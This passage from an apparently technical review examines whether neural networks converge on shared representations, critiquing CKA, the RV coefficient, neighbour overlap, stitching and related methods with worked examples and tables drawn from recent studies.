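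For each pair of models, the study took the highest score over all pairs of layers and calibrated it against the highest scores from shuffled inputs. It then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' ranking by ability.

| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
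| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| RV coefficient | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes similarity | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The RV coefficient and linear CKA are the same quantity here, but their rows differ because they cover different models. To save computation, Gröger and colleagues calculated the RV coefficient only for the four vision models in the DINOv2 family. The rows with 204 pairs mix five families of vision model. If some families score higher than others with every language model, those differences add scatter unrelated to the language models' ability, which can lower the correlation. The two rows therefore don't show that one coefficient is more sensitive.

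The raw correlation of 0.86 for linear CKA and the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw can both be true, because a correlation measures how consistently scores rise, not by how much. Scores that rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.32 would have a correlation close to 1, even though most people would call the trend weak.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears after calibration. But a correlation of 0.45 is not obviously zero, and the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models. If each language model counted as one data point, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.81, which is consistent with either no trend or a fairly strong one.

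The row for debiased CKA is harder to explain. Debiasing alone lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.65, as expected if width had inflated the trend. Calibrating the highest debiased score then lowers the correlation to −0.01. But shuffled debiased scores average zero at any width, so the threshold should be low and calibration should change little. A handful of inputs with unusually large activations in both models may be the cause, since any shuffle that paired them would produce a high score.

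The calibration method also matters, since Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the maximum can reverse a trend that persists when researchers fix the layers in advance. The re-analysis is therefore good evidence that raw CKA exaggerates convergence, but weaker evidence that the models' overall geometry isn't converging.

### Above chance but not converging

All 204 pairs of models agreed significantly more than chance, even on the measures that lost most of their trend. This is unsurprising, since almost any two trained models have something in common when they process matching inputs. The significance test checks whether a pair of models agrees more than it would if the captions were shuffled. It doesn't measure whether agreement grows as models improve, which convergence requires.

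Suppose a small, a medium and a large language model all have a calibrated CKA of 0.12 with the same vision model. With 1,024 inputs, all three scores could be highly significant, but there would be no convergence because the scores don't rise with model size. Scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, from smallest model to largest, would show convergence even though all three are lower than 0.12.

Neighbour overlap kept its trend because its null value is tiny at any width, so there was little for calibration to remove. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on overall geometry. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one because two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

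They found a similar pattern with 1,024 videos and their captions. Calibrated CKA between video models and language models showed no trend with model size. Neighbour overlap rose with the language models' ability, but the rise was clear only for the two larger video models. The researchers think the smaller video models were a bottleneck.

They also argue that models match in which inputs are close together but not in how close they are. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which counts only the nearest points, gave raw scores close to 1 that fell to about zero after calibration. But this test may not be able to detect agreement about distances at all. When a kernel is so narrow that almost every pair of inputs has a similarity of zero, each Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. Any two models then look nearly identical, whether or not the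 inputs are shuffled. With wider kernels the agreement was significant, though it did not grow steadily with model size.

### How local are ten neighbours out of a thousand?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1% of the collection. If the collection contains only a few photographs of cars, they may be each other's neighbours in both models only because nothing else is closer. This overlap doesn't show whether the models would arrange a thousand cars in the same way.

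To find out, they kept the original 1,024 image–caption pairs but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA. With 15 million items to search, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. Correcting for chance agreement changes the scores by at most 0.009, so chance explains very little of this drop. Even the lowest scores were far above chance, which is tiny in such a large collection.

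Overlap between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew, so a larger collection does not automatically reduce overlap. Overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Vision and language models therefore seem to form similar broad categories but differ in which items they place closest together within them. For example, a vision model might place a car next to others photographed from the same angle, and a language model might place it next to others of the same make.

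Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with language-model ability was much weaker when they searched a million Wikipedia items. Even in the original set-up, agreement levelled off for more recent language models. Gröger and colleagues found a steady trend with the same measure, but they used different inputs and models, with only 1,024 items and three older families of language model. Correction for chance doesn't explain the difference, since it hardly affects neighbour overlap.

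Koepke and colleagues think the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that vanishes both reflect the same broad categories. That can't fully explain why only the local agreement kept its trend, because both came from the same models and inputs. Neighbour overlap also counts every input equally, while the RV coefficient gives more weight to directions with high variance and to inputs far from the centre.

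*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to the kind of evidence used for both hypotheses, arguing that measures based on covariance cannot solve the "disjunction problem". Suppose a unit responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights. Its activations alone aren't enough to tell whether it represents horses and sometimes makes mistakes, or represents anything that is either a horse or a cow in the dark. Even if two models matched perfectly, this question would remain open for both. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis would require studying how models use their representations in tasks.

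### Are wider models really more alike?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer another explanation for why wider models have higher CKA scores. They doubt that calculations with random numbers carry over to trained networks, whose activations are far from random. In their account, each input has a few attributes, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and a model gives each attribute its own direction. The inner product between two inputs then has three parts:

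1. A contribution from each attribute the inputs share.
2. Interference between different attributes whose directions aren't quite at right angles.
3. Noise from imperfect training.

The first part depends largely on the inputs, so it should be similar in all models, while the second depends on the model. A wider layer has room for more directions that are nearly at right angles, which reduces the interference and brings the model closer to the common pattern. This would make wider models more alike for a reason other than chance.

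To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They applied them to 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. The dictionary directions were closer to right angles in wider models, but the activation vectors were not. The researchers take the second result as evidence against the chance explanation.

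Both explanations can be true. The null value depends on effective dimension even when the activations are structured, and Gröger and colleagues found that the threshold for beating chance rose with width in trained image models. Shuffling can help separate the two effects because it estimates only the similarity due to chance. If reduced interference were the main reason for the trend in linear CKA, most of the trend should have remained after calibration, but the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

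Bangachev and colleagues also found that centring each model's vectors (subtracting their average) and then rescaling them all to the same length raised neighbour overlap for every pair of models. The RV coefficient always includes centring, but neighbour overlap can be computed without it. Two studies can therefore report different overlaps for the same models and inputs if only one of them centred the data.

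### Comparisons among language models

Recent studies of open-weight language models have found a wide range of similarities. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) used CKA to compare 23 models from eight families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It lists 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. Models from the same family tended to be more similar to each other, and Google's Gemma models were generally less similar to the others.

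The study repeated the comparison with four sets of prompts:

- 1,000 passages from Wikipedia
- 1,319 school-level maths problems
- 1,000 harder maths problems
- 817 questions that test truthfulness

The ranking of model pairs by similarity on Wikipedia passages matched the ranking on school-level maths relatively poorly. The two sets are similar in size, so the mismatch is more likely due to the content of the prompts than to chance inflation. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found a related effect in vision models, where the training objective influenced how well similarities on one set of images carried over to another. A ranking of model pairs may therefore hold only for the kind of input that produced it.

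The higher similarity within families is also hard to explain. Models in a family often share training data, design and the way they split text into tokens, and CKA can't show which of these contribute to the similarity.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) used linear CKA to compare instruction-tuned language models on a set of instructions and a set of trivia questions. Many pairs scored above 0.5, which the paper interprets as meaningful shared linear structure. But two models can score 0.5 by sharing only one direction, if it holds 12.4% of the variance in each and the rest is unrelated between the models and has an effective dimension of 50. The same score could also come from many directions that partly match, which would be a more interesting finding. Removing the leading components would help distinguish these cases.

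*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models from eight lineages on 800 problems in four domains, using linear CKA on the activations at the last token of each problem. It averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of models and grouped the problems by how many models solved them. The paper concludes that models can agree on representations while disagreeing on reasoning.

Comparing scores between groups of problems requires either equal group sizes or debiased scores. If activations varied equally in 50 directions, two unrelated models would score about 0.06 on all 800 problems but 0.34 on a group of 100. Models could therefore seem more similar on very hard problems merely because there were fewer of them. A significance test on the difference doesn't rule this out unless its shuffles preserve the group sizes.

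### Noise and the amount of training data

Training data can also affect how similar models become. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models and text-embedding models on common English words, ordered by frequency and split into overlapping groups of 500. Neighbour overlap was higher for more frequent words, and the drop for rarer words was roughly proportional to one over the square root of their frequency. Errors in statistical estimates usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this is consistent with models having noisier representations of words they have seen less often. The pattern remained when the researchers used only single-token words or only one part of speech.

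They also examined which properties of the models predicted agreement across all 435 pairs of their 30 representations. Agreement tended to increase with the amount of data seen by the less extensively trained model in each pair. Newer models are often larger and train on more data, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of any one of these properties.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, controlled the data directly. They trained pairs of identical networks on separate datasets that followed the same underlying rule but contained different random errors. For a two-layer linear network, they derived a formula for the correlation ρ between what the two networks learn. S is the signal-to-noise ratio, and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions:

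ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1

They measured similarity by how well the nearest neighbours in one network predict the distance rankings in the other. They rejected CKA because it is designed for linear relationships and they also wanted to study nonlinear networks. In the linear case, however, each network's hidden layer varies along only one direction, so the RV coefficient is ρ².

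| Training examples per input dimension | RV when S = 1 | RV when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Less noise makes the networks more alike, except at exactly one training example per input dimension, where they have nothing in common. This is the interpolation threshold, at which a network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly. At this point the inputs vary little in some directions, and fitting the data along those directions greatly magnifies the noise. The noise differs between the two networks, so they learn different things.

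Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks, although the similarity didn't fall to zero. They also trained pairs of image classifiers on separate parts of CIFAR-10, of 100 to 25,000 images each, and replaced some labels with random ones. More label noise made the classifiers less alike, and their similarity was again lowest near the threshold.

Networks that were more accurate on new data were not always more similar to each other. When the linear networks had more examples than input dimensions, pairs trained at different noise levels could have the same error but differ in similarity. When they had very few examples, the networks trained on noisier data made smaller errors but were less alike. This conflicts with a simple reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which better models are always more similar. However, these networks were small, and each pair saw only one kind of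 data.

The dip also seems to conflict with Bangachev and colleagues' finding that models trained on more data agree more. Both results could hold if the models they compared were already well past the threshold, where the formula also predicts that more data increases similarity.

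## Does a high coefficient mean that networks hold the same features or work the same way?

A high RV coefficient shows that two networks arrange the tested inputs in similar ways. The networks can still differ in what information they make available, what features they have, or how they compute their outputs.

### Reading the same information

The coefficient is directly linked to the information that can be read out of the two networks. Harvey and colleagues showed that linear CKA is the average agreement between the networks' best linear readouts, fitted with a penalty on large weights. The average covers every possible target, but a researcher usually cares about only a few.

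Suppose networks X and Y share ten directions of equal variance, which together hold 99% of the variance in each. The last 1% tracks whether a review is sarcastic in the case of X, and an unrelated feature, such as whether the review mentions a date, in the case of Y. Their CKA is 0.999, yet a linear readout could identify sarcasm using X and would do no better than chance using Y.

We can work out how high the coefficient must be to rule out such a loss. If a principal direction of X is completely missing from Y, the highest possible RV coefficient is

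√(1 − p²β)

where p is that direction's share of X's variance and β is X's effective dimension. Y reaches this maximum when it matches X in every other direction.

| Share of variance in the missing direction | Highest RV if β = 10 | Highest RV if β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9995 | 0.997 |
| 5% | 0.987 | 0.935 |
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.707 |

Only a score above the value in the table guarantees that Y contains some trace of the direction. The CKA of 0.99 between the middle layers of two Qwen3 models, described earlier, would be too low to rule out the loss of a direction with 1% of the variance, whichever column of the table is used.

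Harvey and colleagues also calculate the best and worst agreement over all targets of a given length. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2, where K and L are the two Gram matrices. Neither is very informative here. The best case can be high when the networks share a single strong direction. The worst case is never above zero, because centring makes both readouts zero for any target that is the same for every input. Researchers interested in a particular property will learn more by comparing the two readouts for that property alone, which Harvey and colleagues also suggest.

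The penalty on the readouts affects how much low-variance directions count. In CKA, a direction with 10% of the variance has ten times the weight of one with 1% in each Gram matrix. GULP, another measure that fits Harvey and colleagues' framework, uses ridge regression, which gives a direction with variance v the weight v/(v + λ). If λ is 1% of the total variance, these two directions have weights of 0.91 and 0.50. A smaller λ brings the weights closer together but also amplifies noise, as whitening does.

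Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this kind of loss in BERT, a text model with 768 units per layer. They deleted the last layer's principal components one group at a time, starting with the smallest, and trained linear readouts to judge the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They counted the damage as detectable once the damaged layer differed more from the original than the original differed from the same layer of a BERT trained from another random starting point.

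| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Readout accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The readout was 80% accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The damage became detectable with CKA only when about 23 components were left, and by then the readout had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The test shows that a layer can lose much of its readable information and still look as similar to the original as an undamaged layer from another training run. It doesn't show that CKA was wrong about the geometry, because the detection threshold depends on how much BERT models normally differ.

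### Matching features and concepts

If the RV coefficient is exactly 1, every direction in one network has a counterpart in the other that takes the same values on the tested inputs, apart from overall scale. The counterpart may be spread over many units, and the other network may not use it. If the coefficient is below 1, some directions may have no counterpart, so researchers who want to know which features two networks share have to compare the features directly.

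Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method for doing this with image classifiers. It works on one class of object at a time:

1. Take the images that each model assigns to the class, such as blue jays, and cut them into patches.
2. Break down each model's activations for the patches into ten concepts. A concept is a direction in the activations, with a coefficient for each patch that gives the concept's strength there.
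3. Train a sparse linear regression to predict one model's coefficients from the other model's activations, using the same patches for both.
4. Correlate the predicted coefficients with the real ones. This gives a similarity score for each concept.
5. Estimate how much each concept contributes to the decisions of the model it came from.

Matching the two lists of concepts directly would be simpler, but one model might have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout while the other has a separate concept for each. The regression can combine the separate concepts, so it usually gives a higher score than direct matching.

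To check the method, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two bird classifiers on photographs with added pink squares. For one classifier, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of a duck called the common eider and on no other species. For the other, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it carried no information about the species. Both classifiers were about 34% accurate. The first had a concept for the pink square, and that concept's similarity score with the second classifier was about zero. The method therefore detected the planted difference, while still giving high scores to two other concepts for the same duck, its black and white plumage and the water behind it.

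The researchers then compared four pairs of standard vision models, using the layer before the output. Most concepts had a similarity above about 0.6. But in three of the four pairs, several concepts with low or medium similarity were also fairly important to the model that had them. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. When they tried to predict it from a vision transformer's activations, the prediction was too high for weight plates and too low for people. A single coefficient for the whole layer would have mixed this concept with the many that the models shared.

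The researchers then tested whether such differences mattered. They replaced a concept's coefficients in one model with those predicted from the other model, rebuilt the layer's activations and ran the rest of the first model. As a baseline, they did the same with coefficients predicted from the first model's own activations. Less accurate predictions changed the model's outputs more when the concept was important, but even poor predictions had almost no effect when it was unimportant.

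The regression tests only whether a concept is linearly readable from the other model. A vision transformer could contain everything needed to predict "hands lifting a barbell" without using that combination in any decision. The replacement test doesn't show whether the transformer uses it either, because that test measures the concept's effect on the model that supplied it.

Sparse autoencoders, which Bangachev and colleagues used to study the angles between attribute directions, offer much larger dictionaries of features. One could apply the same regression to these features, since it doesn't depend on how the concepts were extracted. A larger dictionary might isolate narrower properties, but two autoencoders could split the same content differently, so a feature without a match doesn't prove that the models differ.

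Matching features by their strongest examples is also risky. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that two concepts can have the same top images but uncorrelated coefficients on all the others. Two image collages that look alike may therefore show agreement on only a few inputs.

### Following differences in accuracy

If two networks give different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises entirely in the final classification step. But networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues note. Neither fact determines how much the representations should differ, so researchers have tested whether similarity scores correspond to behaviour in practice.

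Ding and colleagues took the most accurate model or layer in a collection as a reference. They measured how much each of the others differed from it in representation and accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of differences, where 1 is a perfect score.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and pretraining seed | sentiment readout | 0.91 | 0.89 |
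| Components deleted and pretraining seed | sentiment readout | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed | sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Image classifier training seed | distorted images | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The correlation is high when the collection includes very different layers, but close to zero for some collections of fully trained models that differ only in their random seeds. A researcher deciding whether one model can substitute for another is usually working with a collection of the second kind.

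The test with misleading word overlap shows especially clearly that similar models can behave differently. All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the CKA scores from ordinary sentences only, so the correlation of 0.46 means that the scores contained some information about how the models behaved on the misleading ones. The correlation was too weak to predict how any one model would do.

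Besides the accuracy test described earlier, *ReSi* has one that compares models' predictions input by input. CKA did much better on this test for the BERT models that judged sentiment. Khandait and Gerken list a rank correlation of 0.48, compared with −0.06 for accuracy. The two results can differ because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. For SmolLM2, the correlation with differences in predictions was 0.52, close to its figure for accuracy. For the image classifier VGG19, the correlation for accuracy was −0.20, so models with more similar representations tended, if anything, to differ more in accuracy.

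Other *ReSi* tests control what the models learn. In one, the researchers add an artificial cue to each model's training data. The cue matches the right answer always, sometimes or only as often as chance, depending on the model. They then compare the models on test data where the cue is random. A good measure should give higher scores to two models trained with equally reliable cues than to two whose cues differed in reliability. None of the benchmark's 24 measures did well on every test.

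### Evidence in favour of the coefficient

The best evidence for CKA comes from a more varied set of models. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) studied 19 vision models, including untrained versions of four architectures. For each of 20 image datasets, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations and compared the models' predictions in several ways, such as whether two models got the same images right and confused the same classes. They then correlated these behavioural similarities with the models' representational similarities.

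| Representational measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Neuroscientists often use linear predictivity, a regression measure like the one in the layer-matching test, to compare models with brains. But it is so flexible that it could predict the activations of untrained networks well from those of trained ones.

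The three measures at the top of the table were also the best at separating trained from untrained networks. Bo and colleagues measured this separation as the gap between the two groups' average scores, relative to the spread within the groups. It was 3.73 for Procrustes, 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Trained and untrained networks also differed clearly in behaviour, while convolutional networks and transformers hardly did. A measure that mainly separates architectures therefore reflects a difference that has little effect on what these models do.

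These results support CKA by showing that its scores are related to behaviour. However, the untrained networks may account for much of the correlation. If the contrast between trained and untrained models explained two thirds of the variance in both kinds of score, the correlation would be about 0.66 even if CKA gave no information about differences among the trained models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on coarse distinctions and didn't fully explore finer ones, such as those between random seeds.

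The definition of behaviour also favours CKA somewhat, because the predictions came from linear readouts of the activations being compared, and CKA measures agreement between linear readouts. A model's own later layers might use those activations differently.

The studies by Bo and Ding are therefore compatible. CKA can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, and a shallow layer from a deep one, even if it can't predict which of two well-trained models will fail on sentences with numbers.

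### When function and geometry come apart

The RV coefficient can mislead in both directions, as a small example shows. Two networks process the four inputs from the squares example. One has a single hidden unit, a, which it passes to the output, and the other does the same with b. Because a and b are uncorrelated, the RV coefficient between the two hidden layers is 0.

Now suppose we add a unit to each hidden layer. The unit carries c at three times the strength of the others, and its outgoing weights are zero. The coefficient rises from 0 to 0.988, even though the networks still compute different things and nearly all of the score comes from units that don't affect their outputs.

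The same unit can also lower the coefficient between networks that compute the same function. If we add it to one of two identical copies of network X, which has units a and b, the coefficient between the copies falls from 1 to 0.16, even though both still produce the same outputs.

Braun and colleagues changed the geometry of image classifiers, but not their function, with unused units like this and with duplicated and rescaled ones. They also took two-layer linear networks on a random walk through weight settings that all give the same outputs. When nothing else constrained the weights, the correlation between two networks' Gram matrices fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. A linear readout trained at the start of the walk soon stopped working, even though the network's output stayed correct.

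Separately trained networks often look alike, even though many different arrangements work equally well. Braun and colleagues tested three possible reasons mathematically. They found that resistance to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer into a particular geometry, while doing well on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not.

In their linear networks, small random errors in the weights add an expected loss that grows with

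(sum of squared hidden activations) + (sum of squared outgoing weights)

with constants that depend on the amount of noise in each layer. An unused unit is costly because any error in its outgoing weight, which should be zero, leaks its activation into the output. Shrinking all the hidden activations doesn't solve the problem, because the outgoing weights must then grow and will amplify errors made earlier. The networks that balance these two costs best all have the same Gram matrix, which the training data determine completely. Two such networks trained on the same data would have an RV coefficient of 1.

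Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units that classify handwritten digits. When the researchers added noise to the weights, versions with unused, duplicated or rescaled units lost accuracy faster than the originals. Training that favours small weights could therefore push networks towards a common geometry. The proof covers only two-layer linear networks, so this explanation is plausible for large language models but still needs testing.

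Even among the most robust linear networks, the same hidden-layer geometry does not guarantee the same function. Swapping the output labels "cat" and "dog" changes a network's answers but not the geometry of its hidden layer. For a given function, the networks with the smallest possible weights all share one Gram matrix, but it usually differs from that of the networks most robust to weight noise. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still score below 1.

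### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher runs an input through the early layers of network 1, passes the activations through a small map, and feeds the result into the later layers of network 2. The researcher trains only the map. If the combined network does the task well, network 1's early layers supply what network 2's later layers need.

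The map is necessary even when the RV coefficient is 1. The rectangles of networks A and B from the first section differ only by a rotation, but A's second unit is positive for cats and negative for dogs, while B's is positive for both. A later layer of A that received B's activations directly would therefore treat dogs as cats. A linear map could undo the rotation. It could also undo the tripling of A's second unit, which lowered the coefficient to 0.78, but it could not recover that unit after deletion, even though deleting it left the coefficient at 0.994.

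Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different random starting points, using a map from network 1's activations to network 2's. They fitted the map in two ways. Direct matching uses least squares to bring the mapped activations as close as possible to network 2's. Task matching starts from that solution, then trains the map so that the combined network reproduces network 2's outputs.

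With task matching, stitched ResNet-20 networks were almost as accurate as the originals at most layers. Stitching after the first layer gave the worst result, but still kept 80% of network 2's accuracy. Direct matching worked well at many layers but failed badly at several others. A close match in activations can therefore miss small differences that matter a great deal to later layers.

Csiszárik and colleagues then tracked CKA between the mapped activations and network 2's own activations during task matching. In a ten-layer classifier, CKA fell on average as the stitched network improved. They also stitched a trained network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and trained the map to lower CKA without hurting the outputs. CKA dropped below 0.7, while accuracy barely changed. For comparison, the average CKA after ordinary stitching between separate ResNets was 0.92.

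The opposite failure, in which CKA doesn't reflect a change in performance, also occurs outside artificial examples. Csiszárik and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which networks learned one task after another. The networks' accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically while CKA stayed constant.

The researchers also limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. A map trained on the task did better than one that kept as much of the variance as possible, so the directions with the most variance were not always the most useful to the receiving network. This is a weakness of CKA too, because it gives more weight to directions with more variance.

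Stitching can also succeed when two networks have very little in common. Suppose network 1 separates ten classes of image at a late layer. In a wide layer, a linear map can usually move the centre of each class to the centre of the same class in network 2. Network 2 will then give the right labels, even if the two representations differ in every other way. Csiszárik and colleagues found that accuracy could drop surprisingly little even when one network had learned to recognise objects and the other to recognise attributes of faces. This could mean either that the networks share very general features or that the test is easy to pass, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

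A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Training can leave the map stuck at a poor solution, so the stitched network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best map could achieve. The information might also be present in a form that a linear map can't convert.

### Transferring an intervention

A more specific test is to change one thing inside a network and see whether the matching change has the same effect in another. The steps for two language models could be:

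1. Find a direction in model 1 that changes its behaviour when added to the activations, for example by making its answers more formal.
2. Fit a map from model 1's activations to model 2's, using ordinary texts.
3. Send the direction through the map and add the result to model 2's activations.
4. Check whether model 2's answers also become more formal, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

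This can expose an unused direction that both the RV coefficient and a regression would count as shared. In the example with the added unit c, the networks have an RV coefficient of 0.988, and a regression from either network predicts the other's c perfectly. But changing c has no effect on either network's output, while changing unit a affects only the network that uses it.

The replacement test by Kondapaneni and colleagues is a limited form of the same idea. It inserts one model's version of a concept into a second model and measures the effect on the second model's outputs, but it does not test the first model's own behaviour.

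The result of a transfer depends heavily on the map. A least-squares map mainly fits model 2's high-variance directions, so it may distort an important direction with little variance. The intervention would then fail even if both models used the property in the same way. A large enough push can cause the opposite error by moving model 2 into a state that no ordinary text produces. Its answers might become more formal for reasons unrelated to how it normally controls its tone. Trying pushes of several sizes and checking that the rest of the answer stays intact would make this error less likely.

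Even when a direction transfers cleanly between networks, the researcher has tested only that direction, at one layer, on the inputs they tried. Suppose two networks add pairs of numbers, and each has a direction that represents the size of the first number. Increasing the represented number by one raises both networks' answers by one, even if one network adds digit by digit and the other has memorised a table of sums.
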